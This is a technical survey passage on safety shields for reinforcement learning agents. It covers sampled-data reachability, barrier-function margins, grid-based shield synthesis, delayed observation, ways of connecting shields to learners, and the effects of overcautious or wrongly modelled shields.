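|---|---|
| The agent reacts too late | A model that includes the decision period |
| The agent breaks a rule between two decisions | Reachable sets that cover the whole period |
| States in the same cell of a grid behave differently | Partitions that include every possible transition |
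| Observations or computations are late | Shields for delayed observation |

A reachable set contains every state the system could pass through from a given start.

### When the opponent moves and the agent cannot

Holding an action for a whole time step is riskier against an opponent, because the opponent can keep reacting while the agent cannot. For example, suppose a very small drone is in a corridor 2 metres wide. It can fly sideways at up to 1 metre per second, and a crosswind can push it sideways at up to the same speed. If the drone reacts instantly, it is safe anywhere in the corridor, because it can cancel the push at either wall.

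Now suppose the drone holds its sideways speed for $T$ seconds. Whatever speed it picks, the wind can push it anywhere in a range $2T$ metres wide. If $T$ is at most 1 second, the drone can always pick a speed that keeps this range inside the corridor. If $T$ is any longer, the range is wider than the corridor and no position is safe. The winning region therefore goes from the whole corridor to empty as soon as $T$ exceeds 1 second, rather than shrinking gradually.

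Mitchell and colleagues avoid such surprises by building the period into the game. Let $K_0$ be the set of states that break no rule. Their algorithm repeatedly computes

$$K_{k+1} = \{\, x : \exists u \;\; \forall d(\cdot) \;\; \forall t \in [0,T] \quad x(t) \in K_k \,\},$$

where $u$ is one constant action and $d(\cdot)$ is a disturbance that may change at any moment. A state in $K_k$ is safe for at least $k$ periods, and if the sets stop shrinking, the last one is safe forever. The result is somewhat cautious, because the state has to stay in $K_k$ throughout the period, although it would be enough to be there at the end and break no rule on the way.

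To compute these sets, the algorithm treats the held action as an extra state variable that never changes. Extra variables usually make such computations much slower, but here the program can solve separately for each of a few values of the action. The filter lets the agent choose any action wherever every action is safe for the next period. Elsewhere it restricts the choice, so it intervenes in a band inside the boundary as well as on the boundary.

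Dabadie, Kaynama and Tomlin, in *A Practical Reachability-Based Collision Avoidance Algorithm for Sampled-Data Systems*, used a similar method on two wheeled robots. A person drove one robot and chased the other, which chose each action from a short list of speeds and turning rates and held it for one period. The pursuer could change course at any time. For each action, the program computed the states from which the pursuer could force a collision or reach an already losing state during the period. A state is losing if the pursuer can do this against every action. The losing set stopped growing after three periods, so a lookup table was enough to run the filter on the robot.

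### Violations between two decisions

A car that travels at 20 metres per second and makes a decision every half second covers 10 metres between decisions. It could hit a cyclist and be past the point of impact by the next decision, so a shield that checks states only at decision times would miss the collision. The condition "for all $t$" in the formula above rules this out, but full reachable sets take a lot of computation.

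For barrier functions, a safety margin can do the same job. Usevitch (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, proves that it is enough to tighten the barrier condition at each decision by

$$T \times M \times L.$$

Here $M$ bounds how fast the state can move, and $L$ bounds how much the condition can change per unit of movement. The proof also covers groups in which some agents do everything they can to break the condition, although these adversaries keep each input constant for a period too.

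The margin can be larger than necessary. Suppose, for example, that a drone at distance $h$ from a wall can fly at up to 1 metre per second and there is no wind. The ordinary barrier condition limits its speed towards the wall to $\gamma h$. With a period of 0.1 seconds, Usevitch's margin lowers this limit to $\gamma(h - 0.1)$, which keeps the drone 10 centimetres from the wall. But the ordinary condition is already safe for any $\gamma$ up to 10 per second, because the drone travels at most $h$ before its next decision.

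Engineers have therefore looked for tighter margins. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) develops three less cautious conditions. In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation, controllers using these conditions completed tasks at which earlier methods had failed. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) recalculates the margin at every decision from the local behaviour of the barrier function. The system then stays safe throughout the period if some control satisfies the tightened condition. As in the drone example, the length of the period also puts an upper limit on $\gamma$.

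Keeping a system safe at all times can reduce its performance. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, compared two strategies for a car that has to follow another as closely as possible without coming within 5 metres. The car in front can brake or accelerate freely. One strategy was safe only at decision times, while the other was safe throughout. For the second, they replaced exact values in the model with lower and upper bounds certain to contain the true values throughout the period.

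The list that stored the strategy grew from 1.8 million entries to 5.9 million. The distance between the cars, added up over the drive, rose about 42%, from 1,855 to 2,627, so the car followed less closely. The method also rounds the bounds outwards to whole numbers, so ensuring safety between decisions accounts for only part of these changes.

The shields that Cano and colleagues built in 2026 to enforce limits on speed, acceleration and jerk also work in fixed time steps. They calculate speed as the change in position over one step, divided by the length of the step. This is an average, so a car that speeds up and slows down within a step could exceed the limit without breaking the rule as written. A designer can compensate with a lower limit or a shorter step.

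### Turning a continuous system into cells

A shield built on a grid gives each cell one list of allowed actions. The same action can have different results from two states in the same cell, so the shield is safe only if every action on the list is safe from every state in the cell.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) presents a practical way to build such shields. Its main example is a bouncing ball that a player must keep moving. The state is the ball's height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. A hit drives the ball downwards, and each bounce takes away a random 3% to 15% of its speed. The ball counts as dead once it is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at no more than 1 metre per second. The player loses points for each hit,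 so a learner without a shield has a reason to hit as rarely as possible.

The construction has three steps:

1. Divide the state space into square cells.
2. For each cell $C$ and action $a$, find every cell $C'$ that the system could be in after one period. Write this as $C \xrightarrow{a} C'$.
3. Find the largest set $W$ of cells that satisfies
$$W = \Phi \cap \{\, C : \exists a \;\; \forall C' \quad C \xrightarrow{a} C' \Rightarrow C' \in W \,\},$$
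where $\Phi$ contains the cells with no unsafe states.

The last step is the backward search for finite games, and the shield again allows every action that is sure to stay in $W$.

The second step is the hard one, because a cell contains infinitely many states, and for many systems no algorithm can calculate exactly where they all lead. Brorholt and colleagues instead pick $n$ evenly spaced values in each dimension, simulate one period from every combination, and record where the simulations end. For random effects, they either sample the possible values in the same systematic way or use the worst one, such as the greatest loss of speed in a bounce.

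They compared this with JuliaReach, a program that computes sets guaranteed to contain every reachable state. To test the sampled shields, they let an agent act at random under each shield for a million runs:

| Cell size | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling, $n = 2$ | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling, $n = 4$ | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | Sampling, $n = 2$ | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run |
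| 0.01 | Sampling, $n = 4$ | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, steps of 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, steps of 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

Sampling took 19 minutes and the rigorous method took 41 hours, but they produced largely the same shield. With larger steps, JuliaReach overestimated the reachable states so much that it found no safe strategy. The ball is also a fairly easy case for JuliaReach because its motion between bounces follows linear equations.

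The unsafe run shows the weakness of sampling. With $n = 2$, the program simulates only four states in each cell. If all four end in safe cells but a state between them ends in a losing one, the program misses that transition, and the shield may allow an action that it should block. This can easily happen near the ground, where one state leads to a bounce within the period and its neighbour does not. More samples or smaller cells make missed transitions rarer.

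A million runs without a violation show, with 99% confidence, that fewer than about 5 runs in a million fail. But this bound applies to a random agent in a random environment. Failures might be far more frequent with an opponent that tried to exploit the missing transitions, or with a learner that earned a higher reward from a wrongly allowed action.

In another of their tests, on a circuit that raises the voltage of a power supply, the program with $n = 2$ and large cells built a shield that had no unsafe runs. With $n = 3$ and the same cells, the program found transitions that left no safe strategy from the starting state. The first shield had therefore passed its test even though it came from an incorrect game.

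The definition of safety that Brorholt and colleagues use covers only the states at decision times, so even a perfect list of transitions would not exclude a violation between decisions. This hardly matters for the ball, because a dead ball cannot recover and a later check will find it. It would matter for a car that briefly touches another and then pulls away. A designer can catch such violations by adding an error state to the model, which the system enters at the first violation and never leaves. The next check then detects the violation, provided that the simulation does not skip over it between its own time steps.

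### Uppaal Coshy and later work

Brorholt and colleagues turned the method into the tool Uppaal Coshy in 2025. The earlier prototype needed a fixed decision period, but the tool also accepts periods that vary. In one test, the player of the ball game had to wait a random 0.05 to 0.1 seconds before each choice, and the tool produced a slightly different shield.

The tool handles randomness less carefully than the prototype did. Because it cannot automatically identify every source of randomness in a model, it repeats each simulation a chosen number of times. If an outcome has a 1% probability, twenty repetitions from one starting point miss it about 82% of the time, although the other starting points in the cell offer more chances to find it. Missing it matters because a worst-case opponent could choose that outcome every time.

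If a simulation leaves the grid, the tool reports an error by default, but users can declare the outside safe or unsafe. If they declare it unsafe, the shield for the ball forbids hits at high speed, since these could take the ball off the grid. Declaring it safe makes the shield more permissive, but the guarantee then depends on the outside actually being safe.

The tool built the ball's shield in 218 seconds and then compressed it from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 rectangular regions in 53 seconds. The compressed version allows exactly the same actions. Tests on four models found no unsafe run in 10,000, which puts the failure rate at no more than about 0.05% with 99% confidence. This is much weaker evidence than the 2023 test, which used a million runs.

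Checking shields built from samples against new data can strengthen them. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to propose a larger safe set for a learning agent and a separate batch to test it. The agent keeps its old shield unless the new set passes. This avoids judging a shield by the same samples that produced it, but the guarantee is still probabilistic.

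If a designer needs a worst-case guarantee, the list of transitions must not miss any that the real system could make. JuliaReach and the outward rounding of Ashok and colleagues both achieve this. Dabadie and colleagues used a margin instead. Their robot looked up the nearest grid point and accepted an action only if the stored safety value there exceeded

$$\epsilon = \frac{K}{2}\sqrt{(\Delta x_1)^2 + (\Delta x_2)^2 + (\Delta x_3)^2},$$

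where $\Delta x_i$ is the grid spacing in dimension $i$ and $K$ limits how quickly the value can change. The square root divided by 2 is the greatest possible distance to the nearest grid point, so the margin covers the worst error from the lookup. On the real robots, they raised the margin to half a metre to allow for noise and delay as well. They found this figure by experiment, so the proof does not cover it.

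### Acting on old information

Sensors, networks and computations all take time. Suppose the train's computer needs half a second to decide, and the train is accelerating in the meantime. At 20 metres per second, accelerating for another half-second period is safe only if the train has at least 69.4 metres left when the computation starts. The delay has the same effect here as doubling the period to one second.

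The train can calculate its own future position because it knows which commands have yet to take effect, but it cannot do this for other agents. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built shields that account for every position another agent could have reached since the last observation. In their model, a pedestrian can move 1 metre per half-second step, so after a three-step delay the pedestrian may be 3 metres closer to the car than the sensors report.

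A shield that accounts for delay has to store the agent's most recent actions, which makes the game grow exponentially with the delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore solve the game incrementally, first without a delay, then with a delay of one step, and so on. A state that is losing with a short delay is also losing with a longer one, so the program can discard it before continuing. Cano Córdoba later extended the method to shields that remember fewer actions than the delay would require.

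The shield also needs a rule for replacing an unsafe action when it does not know the current state. One option is to choose the action that leads to the greatest number of steps from danger, averaged over the possible states. Another is to prefer states that would remain safe under the longest delays. The two rules usually gave the same action, and the first was quicker to compute.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in the driving simulator CARLA with a deliberately reckless driver. In one scenario, another car approaching the same intersection could brake or accelerate at will. In the other, pedestrians were near a crossing. To allow for the difference between their grid and the simulator's continuous motion, the researchers overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power. The shields braked earlier as the delay grew, and no test ended in a violation. In the pedestrian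 scenario, however, errors from the grid occasionally let the car reach a state in which the shield had no safe action available. The safety guarantee no longer held in those cases, so the absence of violations there was partly luck.

Building the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. A separate experiment measured what delay costs the agent. A robot collected treasures in a small grid world while a child chased it, and the researchers averaged 100 games of 2,000 steps each:

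| Delay (steps) | Treasures collected | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

With a delay of three steps, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures, because it had to stay further from the child's last known position.

Inaccurate measurements cause a similar problem, since the shield again knows only a range of possible states. Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, start from an estimate with a known maximum error and bound how far the true state could move during the period, including the effect of disturbances. Their simulated wheeled robot avoided obstacles under these conditions. As with delay, the guarantee may not hold if the sensor is less accurate or slower than the designer assumed.

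## How the shield and its permissiveness affect learning

A shield limits which actions an agent can try, and therefore what it can learn from. This often helps, because the agent spends no time on crashes. It can also hurt. One robot collected fewer treasures when its shield had to rely on old observations. The result depends on how the shield connects to the learning algorithm and on how permissive the shield is.

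### Connecting a shield to a learner

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort the possible connections into masking, replacement and projection.

Pre-shields use masking. If the agent has a finite list of actions, the program sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest. With $\pi(a \mid s)$ as the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, the masked policy is

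$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in \text{Safe}(s)} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in \text{Safe}(s).$$

Suppose a drone's policy picks north with probability 50%, east with 30% and west with 20%. If north is unsafe, the masked policy picks east with 60% and west with 40%. Algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state, must also exclude blocked actions when they calculate the value of the next state. Otherwise their estimates would include rewards that the shield prevents the agent from collecting.

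Könighofer and colleagues point out that a pre-shield is easy to add because several popular algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Masking is harder when actions are continuous, like a steering angle. Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the agent's whole range of actions into the safe range, but their method needs both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. If the safe range has another shape, the method has to use a smaller box inside it, which excludes some safe actions.

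Replacement and projection are both forms of post-shield. With replacement, the shield swaps an unsafe action for the fallback or for a random safe action. With projection, it picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. Projection requires a way to measure the distance between actions, which exists for steering angles but not for a choice between "land" and "turn east".

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* suggests another kind of post-shield, in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first safe one. If every action on the list is unsafe, the shield picks one itself. If the agent ranks all its actions, the result is the same as masking the unsafe ones and having the agent take its highest-ranked remaining action.

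The connection also affects which actions the agent explores. Suppose an agent picks a steering value between −1 and 1 uniformly at random, and only values up to 0.2 are safe, so 40% of its proposals are unsafe. Projection changes all of these to 0.2, a fallback of −1 changes them all to −1, and random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range. In experiments, Krasowski and colleagues found that projection to the edge often left the agent with few safe actions in the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row could leave it with almost no choice.

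### Which action gets the reward

With masking, the environment executes the action that the agent chose, so the reward belongs to that action. A post-shield creates an ambiguity, because the agent proposes one action and the environment executes another. Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to record what happened:

| Record | Action credited | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | proposed | as received |
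| Penalty | proposed | as received, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | executed | as received |
| Both | proposed and executed | with the penalty for the proposed action, as received for the executed one |

Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the executed action, because it earned the reward. This suits algorithms that can learn from any data, such as Q-learning. On-policy algorithms, however, assume that the current policy chose every action in the data. When the shield substitutes an action that the policy would almost never choose, it can distort these algorithms' updates.

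Crediting the proposed action treats the shield as part of the environment. In the earlier distance game, +1 is the only safe action at distance 1. If the agent proposes −1 there, the shield plays +1, and the agent learns that the two actions are equally good, which does no harm while the shield is running.

A penalty discourages unsafe proposals without changing which behaviour is best, because the agent could always have proposed a safe action that does at least as well and avoids the penalty. But an agent that explores at random makes more unsafe proposals near the edge of the winning region, so with a penalty, an on-policy algorithm may learn to avoid that edge.

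### Why projection can hide the way to improve

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse a problem they call action aliasing. In the steering example, the proposals 0.3 and 0.9 both become 0.2 and earn the same reward. Suppose the best value is −0.5 and the policy currently proposes 0.9. Learning algorithms for continuous actions usually improve a policy by following the slope of the expected return. Here, a slightly lower proposal doesn't change the return, so the slope is zero and the policy gets no signal to steer further left.

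How severe this is depends on where the engineer puts the projection. If it is part of the environment, a second network, the critic, has to learn its effect from data. The critic only approximates the flat region, so its estimate may still have some slope. If the projection is the last layer of the policy network, the algorithm calculates the slope through it exactly, and the part perpendicular to the edge of the safe range becomes zero.

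Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable returns are the same whether the projection is part of the policy or the environment. In their experiments, aliasing was more harmful when the projection was part of the policy. A penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions helps because it makes 0.9 worse than 0.3, which restores the slope. With suitable remedies such as this penalty, projection in the policy matched or outperformed projection in the environment on a range of tasks.

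### Comparing the connections in practice

Alshiekh and colleagues tested ranked proposals in a 15-by-9 grid, where a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or a moving obstacle. They compared an unshielded agent with shielded agents that proposed either one action or three ranked actions, each with and without a penalty for corrected actions. Over 100 episodes, only the agent with three ranked actions and no penalty found the optimal path.

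Ranking probably helped because it let the agent update its estimates for several actions at once. The penalties can't have made another path optimal, so the penalized agents probably had not finished learning. One small grid is weak evidence against penalties in general, and Krasowski and colleagues found the opposite in a larger comparison.

The experiments used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each combination ran with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds per algorithm. On the quadrotor, the harder task, every shielded agent stayed safe, while the unshielded ones still broke the safety rules after training converged. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and needed fewer interventions than projection.

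Of the four records, the penalty worked best with both replacement and projection. Shielded agents trained with it earned more reward than the average unshielded agent. Crediting the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because a replacement differs more from the agent's choice than a projected action does, so the policy is less likely to choose anything like it.

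They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a similar tool. Small numerical errors sometimes left their projection program without a solution, so it needed a fallback anyway. But their masking method was limited to boxes, and both tasks involve holding a machine steady, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks. The choice of replacement also matters. Ceusters and colleagues found that a fixed fallback beat random replacement in energy management, according to the survey by Krasowski and colleagues.

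### Why the shield should not change during training

Some learning algorithms, including basic Q-learning, provably converge to an optimal policy in any finite Markov decision process if they explore enough. Alshiekh and colleagues extended such proofs to shielded agents by treating the shield and the environment together as one larger Markov decision process, to which the proofs also apply.

The argument requires the shield's rule for replacing actions not to change during training. Suppose a shield replaces "north" with "east" early in training and with "west" later. The agent's estimate for "north" then mixes the results of two different actions, and if the rule keeps changing, the estimate may have no fixed value to approach. The shield can choose replacements at random, but the probabilities must depend only on the current state and the agent's ranking.

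The agent also needs to observe any part of the shield's state that affects the outcome. In the water tank, for example, closing the valve has a different effect when the valve must keep its current setting for two more seconds than when the agent is free to change it.

This condition conflicts with some ways of making shields more flexible. The filter with adaptive conformal inference keeps moving its threshold, and Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing a probabilistic shield as the agent becomes more skilled. An engineer can include the threshold in the state that the agent observes, or eventually stop changing it. If the threshold stops changing, the proof applies from the last change onwards, as long as the algorithm keeps exploring and updating. Learners with deep neural networks usually have no convergence proof even without a shield, so for them a fixed shield is only a sensible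 precaution.

### Adding the shield only after training

An engineer could also train an agent without a shield in a simulator, where crashes are harmless, and add the shield afterwards. Brorholt and colleagues compared this with using the shield during training. They call adding the shield after training "post-shielding", but in this report the term means replacing actions after the agent has chosen them.

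In their cruise-control task, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing. The agents trained for 12,000 episodes with a penalty of 10 for each safety violation. When the late shield blocked an action, several safe actions could be available, so Brorholt and colleagues tried different ways to choose among them:

| Use of the shield | Cost | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| During training and afterwards | 6,912 | not applicable |
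| Only afterwards, random safe action | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Only afterwards, chosen for fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Only afterwards, chosen for lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Only afterwards, chosen by the agent's preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |

Training with the shield in place cut the cost by 39% compared with adding the shield after training and replacing blocked actions at random. Choosing the replacements to minimize cost recovered only a small part of the difference, even after 4,000 more episodes of optimization. The agent trained without a shield had learned a strategy that relied on unsafe actions, and once the shield blocked these, the rest of the strategy was no longer suitable. The agent trained with the shield had learned the best way to drive without unsafe actions.

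The agents trained with the shield also performed better in the other tasks. In the bouncing ball task, their strategy was much simpler because they never had to learn what to do in states that the shield kept them out of.

### How much risk to allow

In one of their two demonstrations with a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues added a hostile second drone and used a shield that allowed no risk. The shielded agent learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, because it did not have to learn to avoid the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward.

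Their other demonstration replaced the hostile drone with wind, which had a 5% chance of pushing the learning drone off course at each step. They compared no shield with shields that limited the probability of a collision within 20 steps to 0, 0.03 or 0.05:

| Shield | Learned route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | shortest route, close to the buildings | most collisions |
| Limit 0.05 | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | higher reward and faster learning than with no shield or a limit of 0 |
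| Limit 0.03 | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | as above, with fewer collisions than at 0.05 |
| Limit 0 | all the way around a building | fewest collisions, lower final reward |

With a risk limit of 0, the shield treated every possible gust as certain, which ruled out the useful route between the buildings. A small tolerance for risk kept that route available while still removing the worst choices from the agent's search.

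A limit of 0.05 applies to each action separately, so the risk over a whole flight can exceed 5%. The shield computes the risk of each action as if the agent would play safely afterwards, and it does not count past risks. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that faces four decisions in a row, each with a safe option and one that fails 10% of the time. A shield with a limit of 10% allows the risky option every time. An agent that always takes it fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, about 34%.

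### When a shield does not lower the final return

Oh and colleagues proved that a shield does not have to reduce the return that an agent can eventually achieve. They compare two problems. In one, an unfiltered agent maximizes expected return among policies that have zero probability of ever failing. In the other, an agent can propose any action, but each proposal passes through a safety filter.

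The filter $\phi$ turns a proposed action $a$ into an executed action $\phi(s,a)$. It is perfect if it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves all safe actions alone. With $W$ and $\text{Safe}(s)$ as before, this means that in every state of $W$,

$$\phi(s,a) \in \text{Safe}(s) \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ for every } a \in \text{Safe}(s).$$

The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and does not change, and that training always starts in $W$. The rewards must be bounded, and the environment must follow the same probabilities and rewards throughout.

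Under these conditions, the agent is safe throughout training, and algorithms that converge in ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with the filter in place. The new result is that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return possible with the filter, then running it with the same filter comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return that any safe policy can achieve.

The proof compares the equations for the best expected return $J(s)$ in the two problems. Behind the filter, it satisfies

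$$J(s) = \max_{a}\big\{\, r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[J(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)] \,\big\},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. As $a$ runs through all actions, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the actions in $\text{Safe}(s)$. The equation is therefore the same as

$$J(s) = \max_{b \in \text{Safe}(s)}\big\{\, r(s,b) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[J(s') \mid s,b] \,\big\},$$

which is the equation for the best safe policy. Because the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal. The filtered policy executes only safe actions and earns the same reward in both problems, which completes the proof.

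### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In the Goal task, a small car had to reach a target without touching pillars or crossing a wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly along a circle inside a square wall.

They tried two filters, both with a learned fallback. One relied on a learned safety value. The other simulated the fallback for up to 100 steps and accepted an action only if the car came to a stop safely. They compared these filters with ordinary training, in which a violation ended the episode, and with constrained policy optimization, an algorithm that limits the expected amount of unsafe behaviour.

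The filter that simulated the fallback had no violations in five runs of each task. The filter with the learned value had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. Agents with either filter matched or exceeded the final return of the unfiltered agents. In the Circle task, the simulating filter also made learning much faster, probably because unfiltered agents that drove fast near the circle often ended up at the wall.

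The agent without a shield earned lower returns because its training had not found the safe policy that the shielded agent learned. It could in principle have learned that policy, so the best return available to it is at least as high. The shielded agent's higher returns therefore do not follow from the theorem.

The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy. Before that, Oh and colleagues trained the fallback and its safety value for 2 million simulated steps, far more than the 100,000 steps for the Goal task or the 150,000 for the Circle task. They argue that an engineer can reuse the filter for any number of tasks as long as the environment and the safety rules stay the same.

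### Speed of learning

The theorem describes the end of training but not how long training takes. Oh and colleagues leave that question open, and the evidence suggests that the answer depends on how often an unshielded agent would fail.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested shields in six grid worlds where the agent could not see the full state. Like the shields for delayed observation, these allowed only actions that were safe in every state the agent could be in. In a maze full of traps, an agent that acted at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded agent therefore had far more early episodes with a reward to learn from.

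The shield helped much less in a game where the agent had to escape from a faster robot. A random agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. The shield mostly blocked actions with a very small chance of collision, so these actions rarely harmed an unshielded agent. A shield also doesn't guide the agent towards the exit.

Carr and colleagues tested whether shielded agents learn faster only because the shield has a model of the environment. They gave some unshielded agents the list of states they could be in. This information sped up learning, but the shield helped more, and only the shielded agents were always safe.

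Shields can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues note that experience of unsafe states may help an agent generalize, and that a restrictive shield can prevent it from exploring enough to find the best policy.

### An overcautious shield

The proof of the theorem also works for imperfect filters. If a fixed filter leaves a smaller set of actions unchanged and replaces every other action with one from that set, the agent converges to the best policy that uses only those actions. The final return then depends on whether the filter allows the best safe policy.

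Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a parcel to the other side of a track. The route across the track takes 4 steps, and the route around it takes 12. The robot earns 1 for the delivery and loses 0.05 per step. A cart moves back and forth on the track, one cell per step, so its distance from the crossing cycles through 1, 2, 3, 2. In each step, the robot moves before the cart. The robot spends one step on the crossing, so entering it is safe if the cart cannot get there in its next move.

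The best return depends on how fast the designer assumes the cart can move:

| Assumption about the cart | Robot may cross when the cart is | Waiting time (steps) | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows its actual cycle | at any distance | 0 | 0.80 |
| Up to 1 cell per step | at least 2 cells away | 0–1 | 0.75–0.80 |
| Up to 2 cells per step | at least 3 cells away | 0–3 | 0.65–0.80 |
| Up to 3 cells per step | at least 4 cells away, which never happens | – | 0.40 |

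Assuming a speed of 2 lowers the robot's return by at most 0.15, but assuming a speed of 3 rules out the crossing and halves the return. More training cannot recover this loss, because the shield will block the crossing however skilled the robot becomes. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in more extreme cases an agent may have only trivial safe actions left, such as standing at the side of the road forever.

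Even the shield with the correct top speed does not meet the theorem's definition of perfect. Oh and colleagues define $W$ by what can happen in the real environment, where this cart always turns around at distance 1. A perfect filter would therefore let the robot cross at any time, but the robot would have no protection if the cart ever failed to turn around. The adversary model in a shield from a safety game usually allows more behavior than can occur in the real environment, so the theorem guarantees only the best return among the policies that the shield allows.

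Uncooperative agents can also violate the assumption that the environment follows fixed probabilities, for example when the cart's driver adapts to the robot's behaviour. The shield still keeps the robot safe as long as the driver stays within the adversary model, but the proofs of convergence and optimality no longer apply.

### Agents that come to depend on the shield

If a post-shield replaces an agent's unsafe action without penalizing the agent, proposing that action has the same value as proposing its replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an optimal policy may therefore contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. This also applies to agents trained with penalties, since penalties do not guarantee that the final policy avoids every unsafe action.

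Pre-shields also make the agent dependent on the shield, because the agent never tries the blocked actions and so has no experience of their results. If an engineer removes the shield, the agent may choose one of these actions because its untrained estimate of the action's value happens to be high.

Carr and colleagues measured what happens when the shield disappears. Their agents trained for 5,000 episodes. In two of the settings, the shield was fully active only for the first 1,000. After that, Carr and colleagues either switched it off at once or applied it at each step with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of violations, averaged over the six grid worlds, with at most one violation per episode:

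| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch-off, almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes ended in a violation. The agents had learned good routes with the shield on, but they still had to learn which actions it had blocked. When the shield faded out gradually, agents could learn this from a few failures while it still blocked most of their mistakes. These agents also kept nearly the same reward as agents whose shield stayed on.

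Carr and colleagues propose this for shields that are too cautious, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous. The agent can use the shield early in training and later take routes that the shield would have blocked. In the warehouse, for example, the robot could eventually learn to cross the track, but only if the engineer can tolerate some collisions with the cart.

The worst-case guarantee ends once the probability of applying the shield drops below 1, because the agent may then propose an unsafe action when nothing blocks it. The five violations after training show that this risk remained even for agents that had learned to behave well. As with shields built from samples, a low failure rate in tests is weak protection against an opponent that seeks out the remaining mistakes.

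An engineer who wanted to remove the shield and keep the guarantee would have to prove that the trained network chooses an action from $\text{Safe}(s)$ in every state of $W$ that it can reach. Carr and colleagues mention such verification as another reason to phase out the shield, since the analysis then has to cover only the network, not its interaction with the shield.

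## What stays guaranteed when the adversary model is wrong

A shield from a safety game protects the agent against every move in the adversary model, but against no other moves. Designers choose that model before they know exactly what the agent will meet, so they can get it wrong.

The distance game is small enough to illustrate them. The agent moves by −1, 0 or +1, and the opponent then closes the gap by 0 or 1.

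| Mistake in the model | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent has stronger moves | It closes the gap by 2 | The agent plays −1 at distance 3, which the shield allows, and crashes |
| The opponent reacts faster | It moves twice in one round | The same crash |
| The opponent has better information | The model treats the move it signals as final, but it can still change it | The agent stays at distance 1 because the opponent signalled 0, and the opponent plays 1 |
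| There are more agents | A second opponent approaches from the other side | Moving away from one means moving towards the other |
| The state estimate is wrong | The sensor reads 2 at distance 1 | The shield allows the agent to stay, and an ordinary move causes a crash |

### Safety up to the first violation

Suppose the agent starts in the winning region $W$ and the opponent makes its first move outside the permitted set $D$ in round $n$. Everything before that fits the model, so

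$$x_0 \in W \text{ and } d_0, \ldots, d_{n-1} \in D \;\Rightarrow\; x_0, \ldots, x_n \in W.$$

The agent is therefore safe until the unexpected move takes effect, however wrong the model is about what happens afterwards. If the move leaves the state in $W$ and the opponent then makes only permitted moves, the guarantee holds again. If the move takes the state outside $W$, even an opponent that keeps to the model can force a crash, although one that isn't trying to cause a crash may not.

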